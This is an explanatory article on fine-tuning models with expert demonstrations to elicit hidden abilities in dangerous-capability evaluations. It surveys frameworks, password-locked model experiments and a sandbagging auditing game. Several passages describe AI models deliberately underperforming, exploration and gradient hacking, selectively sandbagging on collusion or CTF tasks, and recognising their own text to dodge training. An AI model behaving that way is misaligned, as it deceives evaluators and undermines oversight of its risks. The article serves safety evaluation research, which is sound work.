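# Expert-written demonstrations for fine-tuning AI models in dangerous-capability evaluations

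## What an expert demonstration is and why evaluators want one

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give someone real help in causing serious harm, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests before a model's release. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and how heavily to guard it. A score that is too low is a safety problem because it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

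An expert demonstration is a complete worked solution to a task, written as a training example by someone with professional skill in the field. Some evaluators train a model on these solutions before testing it, hoping the score will come closer to the model's best. This is a form of elicitation, which also includes better prompts, more computing time per question, and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

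### Two readings of a low score

A model that scores 5% on a set of laboratory problems may be unable to solve the rest, or it may be able to solve many of them but lose marks because it gets the answer format wrong, stops halfway, or declines to answer. An ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting is called a latent capability, and the score alone does not show whether the model has one.

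The gap can be wide. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured it on 195 general tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or answering research questions. The raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time. After OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, it reached 30% with the same simple scaffolding, a gain about as large as that from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then worked on the prompts, tools and choice of actions and reached 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. The first gain is probably somewhat inflated because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. The tasks also weren't designed to test dangerous abilities. Still, an evaluator who tested only the raw model would have badly underestimated what it could do.

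Developers have run into a milder form of this in their own safety tests. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test. Better prompts may do little to counter this, which is one reason evaluators are interested in training.

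Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small amount of chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is given tasks with their solutions, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to make it more likely to reproduce those solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the behaviour behind the good attempts more likely. SFT can use demonstrations directly. RL depends more on having tasks that can be scored reliably, though a developer may run SFT first so that some of the model's attempts succeed.

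Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on worked solutions to fifty chemistry problems and then tests it on different ones. If its score rises from 10% to 60%, the model very likely knew most of the chemistry already, because fifty examples can teach little of the subject. If the score doesn't change, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the ability, but this inference is weaker because the solutions may have been poor or too few, or the evaluator may have made mistakes in the training. A large rise after fifty thousand examples is hard to interpret, because the training may have created the ability it was supposed to uncover.

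Evaluators may not need to know whether fine-tuning uncovered a skill or taught it, depending on whom they are worried about. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them legally, can fine-tune the model too, and will not care where the skill came from. METR therefore aims to measure the capabilities an outsider could reach with a plausible amount of extra work, whatever their origin.

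### What a demonstration contains

The simplest example comes from computer security, where the solver of a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge proves success by recovering a hidden string called the flag. The demonstration below is for a beginner's puzzle. A file holds one line of scrambled text, and the solver knows that flags in this contest have the form `flag{...}`.

| Reasoning | Command | Result |
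|---|---|---|
| Look at the file first. | `cat message.txt` | `synt{ebgngr_zr}` |
| This could be base64, a common way of writing data as text. Try decoding it. | `base64 -d message.txt` | A few garbage characters, then an "invalid input" error |
| Base64 never contains curly braces, so drop that idea. But the braces sit where a flag would have them, so `synt` should stand for `flag`. From f to s is 13 letters, and from l to y is 13 as well. Shift everything by 13. | `tr 'a-z' 'n-za-m' < message.txt` | `flag{rotate_me}` |

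A trajectory is a full record of this kind, with an agent's reasoning, commands and results on one task. The flag alone would teach a model almost nothing. The dead end in the second row is worth keeping, though an expert in a hurry would leave it out, because it shows how to notice that an idea has failed and what to learn from the failure (here, the braces).

In the other example, a technician runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the everyday method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA, and finds no band on the gel where the copied DNA should be. The size marker in the next lane shows up clearly, so the gel and the stain work. The positive control, a DNA sample that has always copied well, is blank too, so the fault is probably in something both tubes shared, not in the technician's own sample. The technician first suspects the temperature programme, because a colleague used the machine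 the day before, but the log shows the usual settings. That leaves the reaction mix. The tube of nucleotides, the building blocks of new DNA, has been in and out of the freezer for months, and repeated thawing degrades them. The technician repeats the run with a fresh tube, changes nothing else, and both bands appear.

An answer key for this problem would contain only "degraded nucleotides". The demonstration also shows the order of the checks, the reason for that order, and the habit of changing one thing at a time.

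For an evaluation, a virologist would supply this sort of reasoning about experiments with viruses and cell cultures, explaining what an odd result most likely means and which control would settle the question. A chemist might explain how to plan the preparation of a compound, why a reaction gave less product than it should have, or how to read the instrument data. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, would provide trajectories from practice networks, including wrong turns. All three can work on harmless organisms, compounds and machines, but the evaluator then has to argue that the skill carries over to the dangerous case.

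Evaluators also pay experts for other work that can be mistaken for demonstrations. Experts write test questions and the rubrics that list what a grader should look for in an answer. They take the test themselves to set an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach. They also rate model outputs. METR, for example, used 8,947 human ratings of single actions to train a second model, which then picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Such ratings help select among actions a model can already propose, whereas a demonstration can show it one it would not have proposed. The number of experts who worked on an evaluation is therefore a poor guide to the number of demonstrations behind it.

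Reviewers reject some expert demonstrations for errors or missing steps, so the number submitted is higher than the number that can be used. The share they accept is called the acceptance rate. The cheap alternative to an expert demonstration is a model-written trace, a worked solution written by an AI model.

Fine-tuning can mean training a model to stop refusing requests or training it to be more skilled, and the difference matters when reading developers' reports. Developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses half the questions on a biology test will score badly whatever it knows. Removing the refusals for a test doesn't require a virologist's time. But a model that misunderstands a procedure will still misunderstand it afterward, and will give wrong answers where it used to refuse. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse therefore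 leaves any gaps in its skill unaddressed.

### Which failures a demonstration could fix

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are the most detailed public guidance on this. They start with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. The evaluator then reads the remaining failures and sorts them by how easily someone could fix them.

Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, or gets instructions that a bug has cut off. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept or lacking knowledge of the field, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall between the two. For example, an agent that runs out of budget because it checks every step so carefully would do better on that task if it hurried, but worse on others.

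The type of failure determines what the evaluator may fix and when. The evaluator can fix spurious failures even during the final test, by patching the run or counting it as a success. The evaluator tries in good faith to fix real failures before the final test, and any that still occur during it count against the model. The evaluator may treat trade-offs either way.

Expert demonstrations are more than evaluators need to fix spurious failures. By METR's criterion, an attentive person with no knowledge of the field can spot and correct the ones that come from a model's habits, and a relatively small amount of training data removes them. The reason to pay a specialist is to address real failures, where METR thought it unclear whether any elicitation would help, and some of the trade-offs. Several of those trade-offs involve judgement that an expert's trajectory shows well, such as when to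 abandon an approach and when to look something up.

However, METR also lists a trade-off, the habit of working in ways that suit people better than they suit AI agents, such as doing arithmetic mentally instead of in code, or clicking through windows instead of typing commands. A model that imitates human experts could pick up more of this habit.

Evaluators do all their trial and error on development tasks and hold back the test tasks until the end, because repeatedly adjusting a model against the same problems fits it to those problems. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks is a warning that this has happened. METR suggests a separate pool of training tasks for collecting fine-tuning data, and demonstrations belong there. If solutions to the test tasks get into the training data, they contaminate the evaluation and inflate the score. According to METR, signs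 of contamination include long verbatim quotation of an existing solution and a high score from an agent that shows little understanding of the task. A surprisingly good result alone is not enough reason to discard a task.

METR suggests another check, which is relevant to sandbagging. The evaluator takes a model trained to act less capable unless it sees a password, and runs the whole procedure on it without the password. If the elicitation is good enough, the password lock should not change the final score.

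METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure behave as described. The scheme offers only a sensible way to think about where an expert's time might be useful.

### What safety frameworks and the EU code require

Large developers publish frameworks that set out how they test for dangerous capabilities. Their demands on fine-tuning are thin.

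OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a requirement. It says evaluations should approximate what an adversary could get out of the model, using the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It gives fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" as an example of matching the test to the adversary's access. That passage doesn't call for training on expert solutions if the model stays on the company's servers. But OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may turn out to do, and repeats the point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules.

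OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, was more general. In it, OpenAI explained the way it had set up its risk categories partly by noting that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities". When the 2025 version came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune (2025) reported. The clause on released weights only partly addresses his complaint. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the text may soon change again.

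In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind promises "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in evaluations. Fine-tuning might count as an augmentation, but the framework mentions it only as a way of making models safer. Google DeepMind concedes that other actors may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative.

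Anthropic has moved away from specific rules. Its first policy, from 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general duty to match the efforts expected of adversaries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to consider a full new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation advances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, does not require fine-tuning. It commits the company to regular risk reports that present its capability evaluations and results, but leaves the choice of methods open.

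The broadest demand comes from the European Union. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers could do and to the model's expected use. The Future of Life Institute's summary in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning as one example, alongside tools, scaffolding and prompts. The European Commission notes that the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission was due to start enforcing against such models in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

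Not one of the three companies' frameworks specifies who should write the examples for fine-tuning, or how many there should be.

Very little is public about sets of expert-written demonstrations for this purpose. METR gave fine-tuning on human demonstrations as an example of an obvious technique that its 2024 agents had not used. The main account from a developer is OpenAI's report on the worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, its openly released models. In security, the writeups in which CTF competitors explain how they solved a challenge are a partial substitute, though competitors write them for each other and not for a model. Developers may have such sets without disclosing them. Good worked solutions to dangerous tasks would be dangerous to publish, and companies also guard their training methods. Anthropic's policy lists both public safety and trade secrets among the reasons for redacting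 parts of its risk reports.

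## The theoretical case for imitating experts, and its limits

Safety researchers proposed fine-tuning on expert demonstrations mainly to help show that a model can't do something dangerous. This is harder than showing that it can, because one success is enough to show ability, while an evaluator who sees no successes still has to argue that the model is incapable.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave an early and detailed account of the argument for imitating experts in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and several British industries already use them. One kind, the inability argument, holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if its developer published the weights and lifted every restriction. Clymer and colleagues compare such a model to a robber who won't steal a diamond because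 he is an infant.

Nobody can safely ask a model to make a weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. They choose tasks that a model would have to be able to do in order to make a weapon. A red team, whose members play the attacker, does the proxy tasks, records how it did them, and fine-tunes the model on the records. If the model still fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability to make a weapon.

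That conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Clymer and colleagues list four ways in which the training can fail to bring out an ability, and turning their list round gives the premises that the developer needs:

1. The demonstrations show a way of doing the task that suits the model at least as well as any other way open to it.
2. The training process works, meaning that it finds the changes to the weights that would let the model follow the demonstrations.
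3. The demonstrations are numerous and varied enough for the model to carry what it learns over to new tasks.
4. The model does not resist the training.

If all four premises hold, a model with the ability would pass after training, so a model that fails doesn't have it. This reasoning is valid, but Clymer and colleagues thought researchers did not yet understand when the premises hold.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that evaluators see a 30% chance that a model has some ability, and that the training would miss the ability one time in five. If the model then fails the test, the chance drops to about 8%. If the training would miss the ability three times in five, the chance drops only to about 20%, which is little reassurance given the expense of a few hundred demonstrations.

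The full inability argument also assumes that the proxy tasks were well chosen, that the red team thought of the strategies a real attacker would use, and that the model won't gain the ability later. Better demonstrations don't support any of these assumptions. Clymer and colleagues recommend adding a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the task, because a model that fails even those is probably a long way from being able to do the dangerous one. They also expect that inability arguments will eventually stop being true, because an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

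### Why training on solutions looked hard to cheat

Clymer and colleagues called SFT the "gold standard" for inability arguments. They wanted evaluators to use RL as well, but thought that a failure of RL was weaker evidence of inability, since RL can only reinforce what the model happens to try. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes SFT as the most widely adopted way to recover abilities that a model hides.

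Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar case in his essay "When can we trust model evaluations?", which considers what a model would have to do to hide an ability from different kinds of test. If the evaluators only ask questions, the model can give wrong answers. If they use RL, it can avoid ever succeeding, so there is nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Training on worked solutions prevents it, because the evaluators supply the successful attempts themselves.

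A model could then escape only by gradient hacking, which means arranging its own thinking so that training fails to change it in the intended way. For instance, it might commit to failing badly if it notices that its goals have changed. Hubinger thought this very difficult, since the model would have to predict how changes to its weights would alter its reasoning. He expected the results to be trustworthy until models were well beyond human ability, as long as evaluators split one pool of tasks at random into training and test tasks. He made an exception for models that can edit their own weights or keep a database of their commitments.

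*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses evidence from tamper resistance, the attempt to build models whose safeguards survive further training, to argue that a model would struggle to resist supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers working on tamper resistance control the data and the training process, and can optimise the weights directly for resistance. A model trying to resist on its own has far less control. Yet ordinary fine-tuning has consistently undone a prominent tamper-resistance method, so a model should find resistance even harder. This inference depends on the limits of current tamper-resistance methods, which will probably improve, and it doesn't extend to reinforcement learning (RL). Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively, and these models resisted RL-based elicitation on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

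A more general claim is sometimes used to support the same conclusion. According to *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, if a model isn't wildly superhuman, existing training methods can almost always get it to do any task that it is capable of doing and that people can check. The example is a computer that shows a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. People who don't know how to hack the computer can still see the banana, but they couldn't write a demonstration. So the hypothesis could be true and SFT on expert solutions could still miss the ability.

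### Duller failures

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer notes that Hubinger treats gradient hacking as the main way supervised fine-tuning could fail. Clymer says he is worried about "more boring failures".

One limit of imitating experts is that evaluators may run out of examples. Clymer expects that a few would be enough to stop a model from sandbagging, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse". That is encouraging for evaluators who suspect a model of hiding a skill it could use immediately. But a few examples may not be enough if the model needs practice before it can use the skill reliably, and collecting more is expensive because it takes experts' time.

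The examples may also be too narrow. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who puts five in the training set and five in the test set, including one that involves colluding with another model. A model might sandbag only on the collusion task, because it matters most strategically, and training on the other five tasks would not remove this behavior. Hubinger's random split gives real protection with thousands of tasks, but much less with ten. Some evaluators also deliberately keep the training tasks unlike the test tasks, to avoid teaching the skill they are testing, which makes the problem worse.

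The optimisation can also fail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a detailed argument that a model can't carry out computer attacks. The objections a developer must answer include training that never converges or doesn't generalise to new examples. Clymer suggests that a future model trained only on stretches of a few days might generalise and become able to learn on the job for a month. Its developers might then have no training method that works over a month and could bring out that ability.

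An evaluator can catch some of these failures by checking whether the model at least learned to reproduce the demonstrations. If it didn't, the training went wrong and the test result is weak evidence about the model's ability.

### When the model's best method is not a human one

SFT penalises a model for departing from the demonstration, including when the departure is an improvement. A chess program trained to imitate club players will play roughly like a club player, even if other training would have made it much stronger. This leads to Clymer's condition that the score after training is a reliable upper bound only if people can demonstrate actions at least as effective as the model's own.

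Experts may meet this condition even when a model is better than they are, because they can take more time. Clymer points out that someone can spend a week constructing an action that an AI agent generates in five minutes, so the condition may not fail until models are far beyond human ability. This argument works well for tasks that people do better with more time, such as planning an experiment or reading unfamiliar code. Working this slowly is expensive, however, since two hundred demonstrations at a week each would take one expert about four years.

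More time helps less when the model has a different kind of advantage. Clymer gives the example of a model that has read so much of the internet that it recognises who runs an anonymous account from their writing style, which a human tester is unlikely to think of demonstrating. Agents also already work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they checked their score about eight times as often as the human specialists did and wrote out very large amounts of reasoning. An agent that learned to work like the specialists might do worse, so METR's worry about agents picking up human habits also applies to the upper bound.

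A reader of Hubinger's essay made a version of this point using the arcade game Q*bert, in which a learning program had once discovered a bug. The reader argued that a model imitating expert players has to master many difficult skills to reach a very high score, while a model trained with RL might only have to find the bug. Hubinger agreed, and replied that finding some way to do a task and doing it as humans do are separate capabilities. Evaluators may care more about the second if they want to know whether a model can replace skilled human labour. In a dangerous-capability test, though, a model that reaches the harmful result by a strange method is as dangerous as one that uses a familiar method.

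The objection is probably strongest in computer security, where an agent can make thousands of quick attempts and see immediately whether one has worked. It should be weaker where each attempt takes a week of laboratory work, because the model can't replace judgement with mass trial and error.

### Text people write and text models write

A demonstration can show the right method and still be poor training material, because of how SFT works. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

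L = −Σ log p(wₜ | task, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t in the demonstration and p is the probability the model gave it, given the task and everything before it. The sum is large when the demonstration keeps surprising the model.

An expert solving the scrambled flag `synt{ebgngr_zr}` might write only "Rotation by 13" and the answer. The model would normally count the letters from f to s first, but now it has to predict "13" without counting. It can reduce L by memorising that puzzles like this have the answer 13, or by getting into the habit of announcing a number without working it out. Both will hurt it on a puzzle with a shift of 7. At test time, the model also has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes, which is another reason for experts to leave their dead ends in.

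*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) compared training on expert-written and model-written solutions to the same 50 problems. Former competition mathematicians wrote the expert solutions, recording their thinking in great detail. The model-written solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built for long reasoning, and were only somewhat longer. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, solved 5.5% of 256 new competition problems after training on the expert solutions and 19.3% after training on the model-written ones.

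To try to close the gap, the volunteers marked the stages of each solution with phrases like "But wait...", added simple special cases, and finally rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them. None of these versions scored higher than the first. Having an AI model edit the last version raised the score to 10% at best. Model-written traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, and deleting phrases like "but wait" from the traces made little difference. The model-written traces seem to have helped because they showed a consistent way of working through a problem, and the researchers suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made this harder to learn.

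An evaluator who had only the human solutions would have seen the model fail about 95% of the problems, and might have written an inability argument. Fifty different examples were enough to show that this argument was wrong. However, the result comes from one raw model that had not yet learned to reason at length, and from mathematics, where the model may already know most of the facts it needs. In virology, an expert's knowledge could matter more than how it is presented.

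Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found a similar failure and a way around it. They collected human solutions to 417 competition problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Training directly on the solutions gave high scores on those problems but made the model worse on new ones. An evaluator who checks only that the model has learned its demonstrations would miss this.

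To fix this, the team showed each solution to a copy of the same model and had it rewrite the reasoning in its own style, with the skipped steps filled in. A copy that has been given the answer tends to fudge the steps leading to it. The team therefore also trained the model away from the reasoning of another copy, which had seen only the intermediate results and tended to jump between them. The model then improved on new problems, including harder ones. It got worse when the team gave it only the final answers and let it make up the reasoning. The experts' reasoning evidently helped, but it had to be rewritten before the model could use it.

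This also qualifies the reply that people can spend a week on a demonstration. If the expert condenses that week's work into two tidy pages, the solution may be excellent but further from anything the model would write.

The mismatch could also matter if a model is sandbagging. Redwood Research warns that models may be able to recognise text they wrote themselves. A sandbagging model with this ability could imitate the expert faithfully during training, when the text is plainly someone else's, and underperform again in the test, when the text is its own. One countermeasure is to insert human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that it can't predict whose words come next.

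### Two different aims

Clymer distinguishes two things evaluators mean by elicitation. They use human-bounding elicitation to estimate how much a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. They use generalization-bounding elicitation to estimate how well the model itself might perform once deployed, including when it has been holding back during the test.

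For a human adversary, the evaluator mainly has to compare the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. Clymer gives the example of a red team of a hundred full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model and are probably more skilled. The red team's methods only need to be better than the adversary's. The team can't outdo the whole community that publishes improvements to open models, but it can read what they publish and repeat its tests.

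Evaluators' training data looks much worse when compared with a state's. *Safety case template for frontier AI* points out that a government might have a private database of software vulnerabilities to train on, and suggests setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for this.

Bounding the model's full ability requires all four premises, even if the human adversary is weak. Official documents don't always distinguish this aim from bounding what people can do with the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, calls for evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities", and then for uncovering the full range of what people can use them to achieve.

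A puzzle contest shows how the same demonstrations can be enough for one aim but not the other. Contestants decode famous quotations in which each letter stands for a different one. Last year's winner solved 60 out of 100. The organiser pays three former champions to spend two months trying to get a model to solve such puzzles. They try every prompt they can think of and write 200 worked solutions, in which they count letters, guess the short words and test the guesses. After training on these, the model solves 45 out of 100 new puzzles.

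The organiser's first concern is cheating. The contestants are amateurs with a weekend to prepare, and none of them could match the time and skill the champions have put in. A contestant is therefore unlikely to get the model much past 45 and has no obvious way to reach 60. The champions' solutions are good enough for this purpose even if their methods don't suit the model, because the contestants are no more likely to find methods that do.

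Next the organiser considers entering the model as a guest player, and wants to promise that it can't beat last year's winner. The 45 is not enough to support that promise, because the model has read a great many published quotations and might be able to recognise many of them from just the word lengths and the pattern of repeated letters. None of the champions could have demonstrated this, because nobody remembers that many quotations. The training taught the model to count letters, which it does clumsily, and the score reflects that. Another 200 solutions from the same champions would probably raise the score a little without testing for recognition. To test for it, the organiser could reward the model for any correct answer, however it got there, though the ability could still stay hidden if the model never tried recognition in training.

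## Controlled experiments: how many demonstrations, and how good

When a model fails a test even after training on good solutions, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the training failed to bring out an ability or the model never had it. To measure how often training fails in this way, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities in models and then tried to recover them.

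### Hiding an ability behind a password

METR's suggested check on an elicitation procedure uses a password-locked model, which does a task well only when its prompt contains a password. For programming problems, Greenblatt and colleagues made one as follows:

1. They took a capable coding model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on solutions by GPT-4, to make it as good at the task as possible. Call the result the strong model.
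2. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the strong one. This weak model makes real attempts at the problems, but much worse ones.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the capable model to answer like the strong model if the password was there and like the weak model otherwise. This is the locked model.
4. They then acted as if they didn't know the password, trained the locked model on demonstrations for other problems, and measured how far its score rose.

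The training set for the third step is

D_lock = {(x, y) | x ~ 𝒟, y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) | x ~ 𝒟, y ~ π_strong(x)}

Here x is a problem drawn at random from the collection 𝒟, and y is the answer the model learns to give. The weak and strong models' answers to x are π_weak(x) and π_strong(x), and ∪ combines the two halves into one set. In the second half, pwd + x + pwd is the problem with the password before and after it. Both halves draw on the same problems, so the model can tell which kind of answer to give only from the password.

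The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The team put other text in its place, such as a remark about swordfish, in four-fifths of the weak examples so that the model would not react to just any extra sentence.

This design is useful because the score with the password shows what the model can do. The evaluator can compare that score with the one reached after training on demonstrations to see whether the training worked and, if it fell short, by exactly how much.

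### What the demonstrations recovered

The team locked models on four tasks.

| Task | Problems | Source of the good demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | GPT-4 | A few, but the score stays below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 15,439 | Answer key | A few hundred |

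On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions probably took more because each answer is just one letter out of four, which carries at most two bits of information and is easy for a model to memorise. A worked solution shows the model hundreds of words of competent work, so evaluators have a reason to pay experts to write out their reasoning even when the test is multiple choice.

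Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the team used solutions by Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below its own full ability, even when the team added more of these solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations by an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version was worse at the task, its demonstrations may have kept Claude 3 from showing its full ability.

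The third task shows that good demonstrations can also fall short. GPT-4's explanations were correct, but the locked model couldn't imitate them well. Training on the strong model's own explanations brought the locked model close to the ceiling, presumably because the strong model started as a copy of the same base model and its writing was easier to imitate. An evaluator doesn't have a strong copy like this to generate demonstrations.

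The team also tested whether demonstrations of one kind of problem would unlock others. For mathematics they did so completely, across subjects and levels of difficulty. For the multiple-choice questions it depended on the subject. When the team locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one also unlocked the other, and this usually worked even if each had its own password. One explanation is that a model learns "give correct answers" more easily than "give correct answers in biology". However, the locks with separate passwords were of lower quality to begin with, so the result for those locks is weaker evidence.

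The team also tried RL, which needs no demonstrations but needs a way to recognise a good answer. In one version, the locked model produced 640 attempts, the team trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

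When the team trained the model on a few mediocre demonstrations before switching to RL, it often reached a high score in fewer steps than with RL alone. This matters if the available experts are only moderately good at the task. Training only on their solutions would cap the model's score, but those solutions can give RL a starting point if somebody can grade the results.

### How realistic the locks are

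Some of these locks may have been too easy to break. On two of the four tasks, even training on a few of the weak model's bad answers raised the score slightly, so part of the recovery may come from disturbing the lock in any way. Greenblatt and colleagues judged this effect much too small to explain their main results.

They also tested whether a lock added late in training is unusually shallow. They trained very small models from scratch on a toy problem, applying a chain of simple functions to a row of four numbers. Models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterward, which is still a small number. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on a large model because it would have cost too much.

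Researchers were still using password-locked models in late 2026. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* adds a second kind of password-locked model, in which training also changes the model's internal representations when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the lock harder to break. But researchers deliberately put any such lock in place, whereas a model that decided for itself to sandbag might do so for different reasons in different situations, and could react to the attempt to unlock it.

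### The auditing game

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which model they had locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested what happens when evaluators don't know. They worked mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, with colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming and on which tests.

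| Model | Made from | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to imitate a much smaller Llama on many tests, unless it sees a password |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to underperform only on CTF-style tasks, unless the description of its tools has unusual indentation |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Left its abilities alone, but taught it to overuse double negatives |
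| Maple | Mistral Large | Left its abilities alone, but taught it to switch languages while reasoning |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Added layers that do nothing, so that it looks like a bigger model |

The last three are honest models with odd habits, there to mislead the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and look inside the models, but could not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit for release.

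In the second phase, the blue team could train each model on up to sixteen solutions per test. Claude wrote these solutions as a stand-in for the small number that people could write. The team used only one solution at a time. They picked a problem that was hard for the model, trained the model repeatedly on Claude's solution, and kept the version that scored best on the test.

A single demonstration recovered all of Cedar's hidden capability on every test where the blue team tried it, and the team correctly changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak for the CTF test. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points.

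Supplying the password, however, raises Oak's score by only 13 points. The demonstration therefore both undid the lock and improved the model beyond its unlocked performance. Part of the difference may come from keeping the version with the best test score, which favours lucky results. Either way, an evaluator who attributed the whole 35-point rise to sandbagging would be wrong about most of it.

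The honest models showed the same problem more plainly. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions from one demonstration, so the blue team continued to suspect it. An ordinary small Llama, used as a comparison because they knew it was honest, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The demonstration had contaminated the test, and a careless evaluator could make the same mistake with a laboratory problem that has only one sensible answer.

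Even with training allowed, the blue team got only two of the five models right. The demonstration reliably recovered hidden ability, but it was a poor way to detect sandbagging because honest models also do better after seeing how to answer. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it is there. This helps evaluators find out how dangerous a model is, but not whether it can be trusted.

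### When the demonstration is for a different task

The Oak results also show that unlocking a model on one task does not always unlock it on others. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and one demonstration on a science question raised its CTF score by 17 points. But a demonstration on reasoning puzzles raised Oak's score on those puzzles by 7 points and did not improve its CTF score. Oak resembles Clymer's hypothetical model that sandbags only on the collusion task.

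The result limits how useful solutions about harmless organisms or practice networks are to evaluators. If only a model's dangerous abilities are hidden, fine-tuning on those solutions may not reveal them. The earlier experiments are more encouraging because demonstrations in mathematics unlocked programming ability, but Oak's makers had trained it specifically to be selective.

The blue team also trained the models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost nothing, but scores did not improve on any model and mostly got worse. By contrast, according to Taylor and colleagues, the same technique worked on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). Taylor and colleagues think the results probably differ because earlier studies removed refusals using questions much closer to the test. The two studies agree on ordinary fine-tuning, since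 Hofstätter and colleagues also found that a few examples of the task recover the abilities of password-locked models.

### Small training sets for ordinary models

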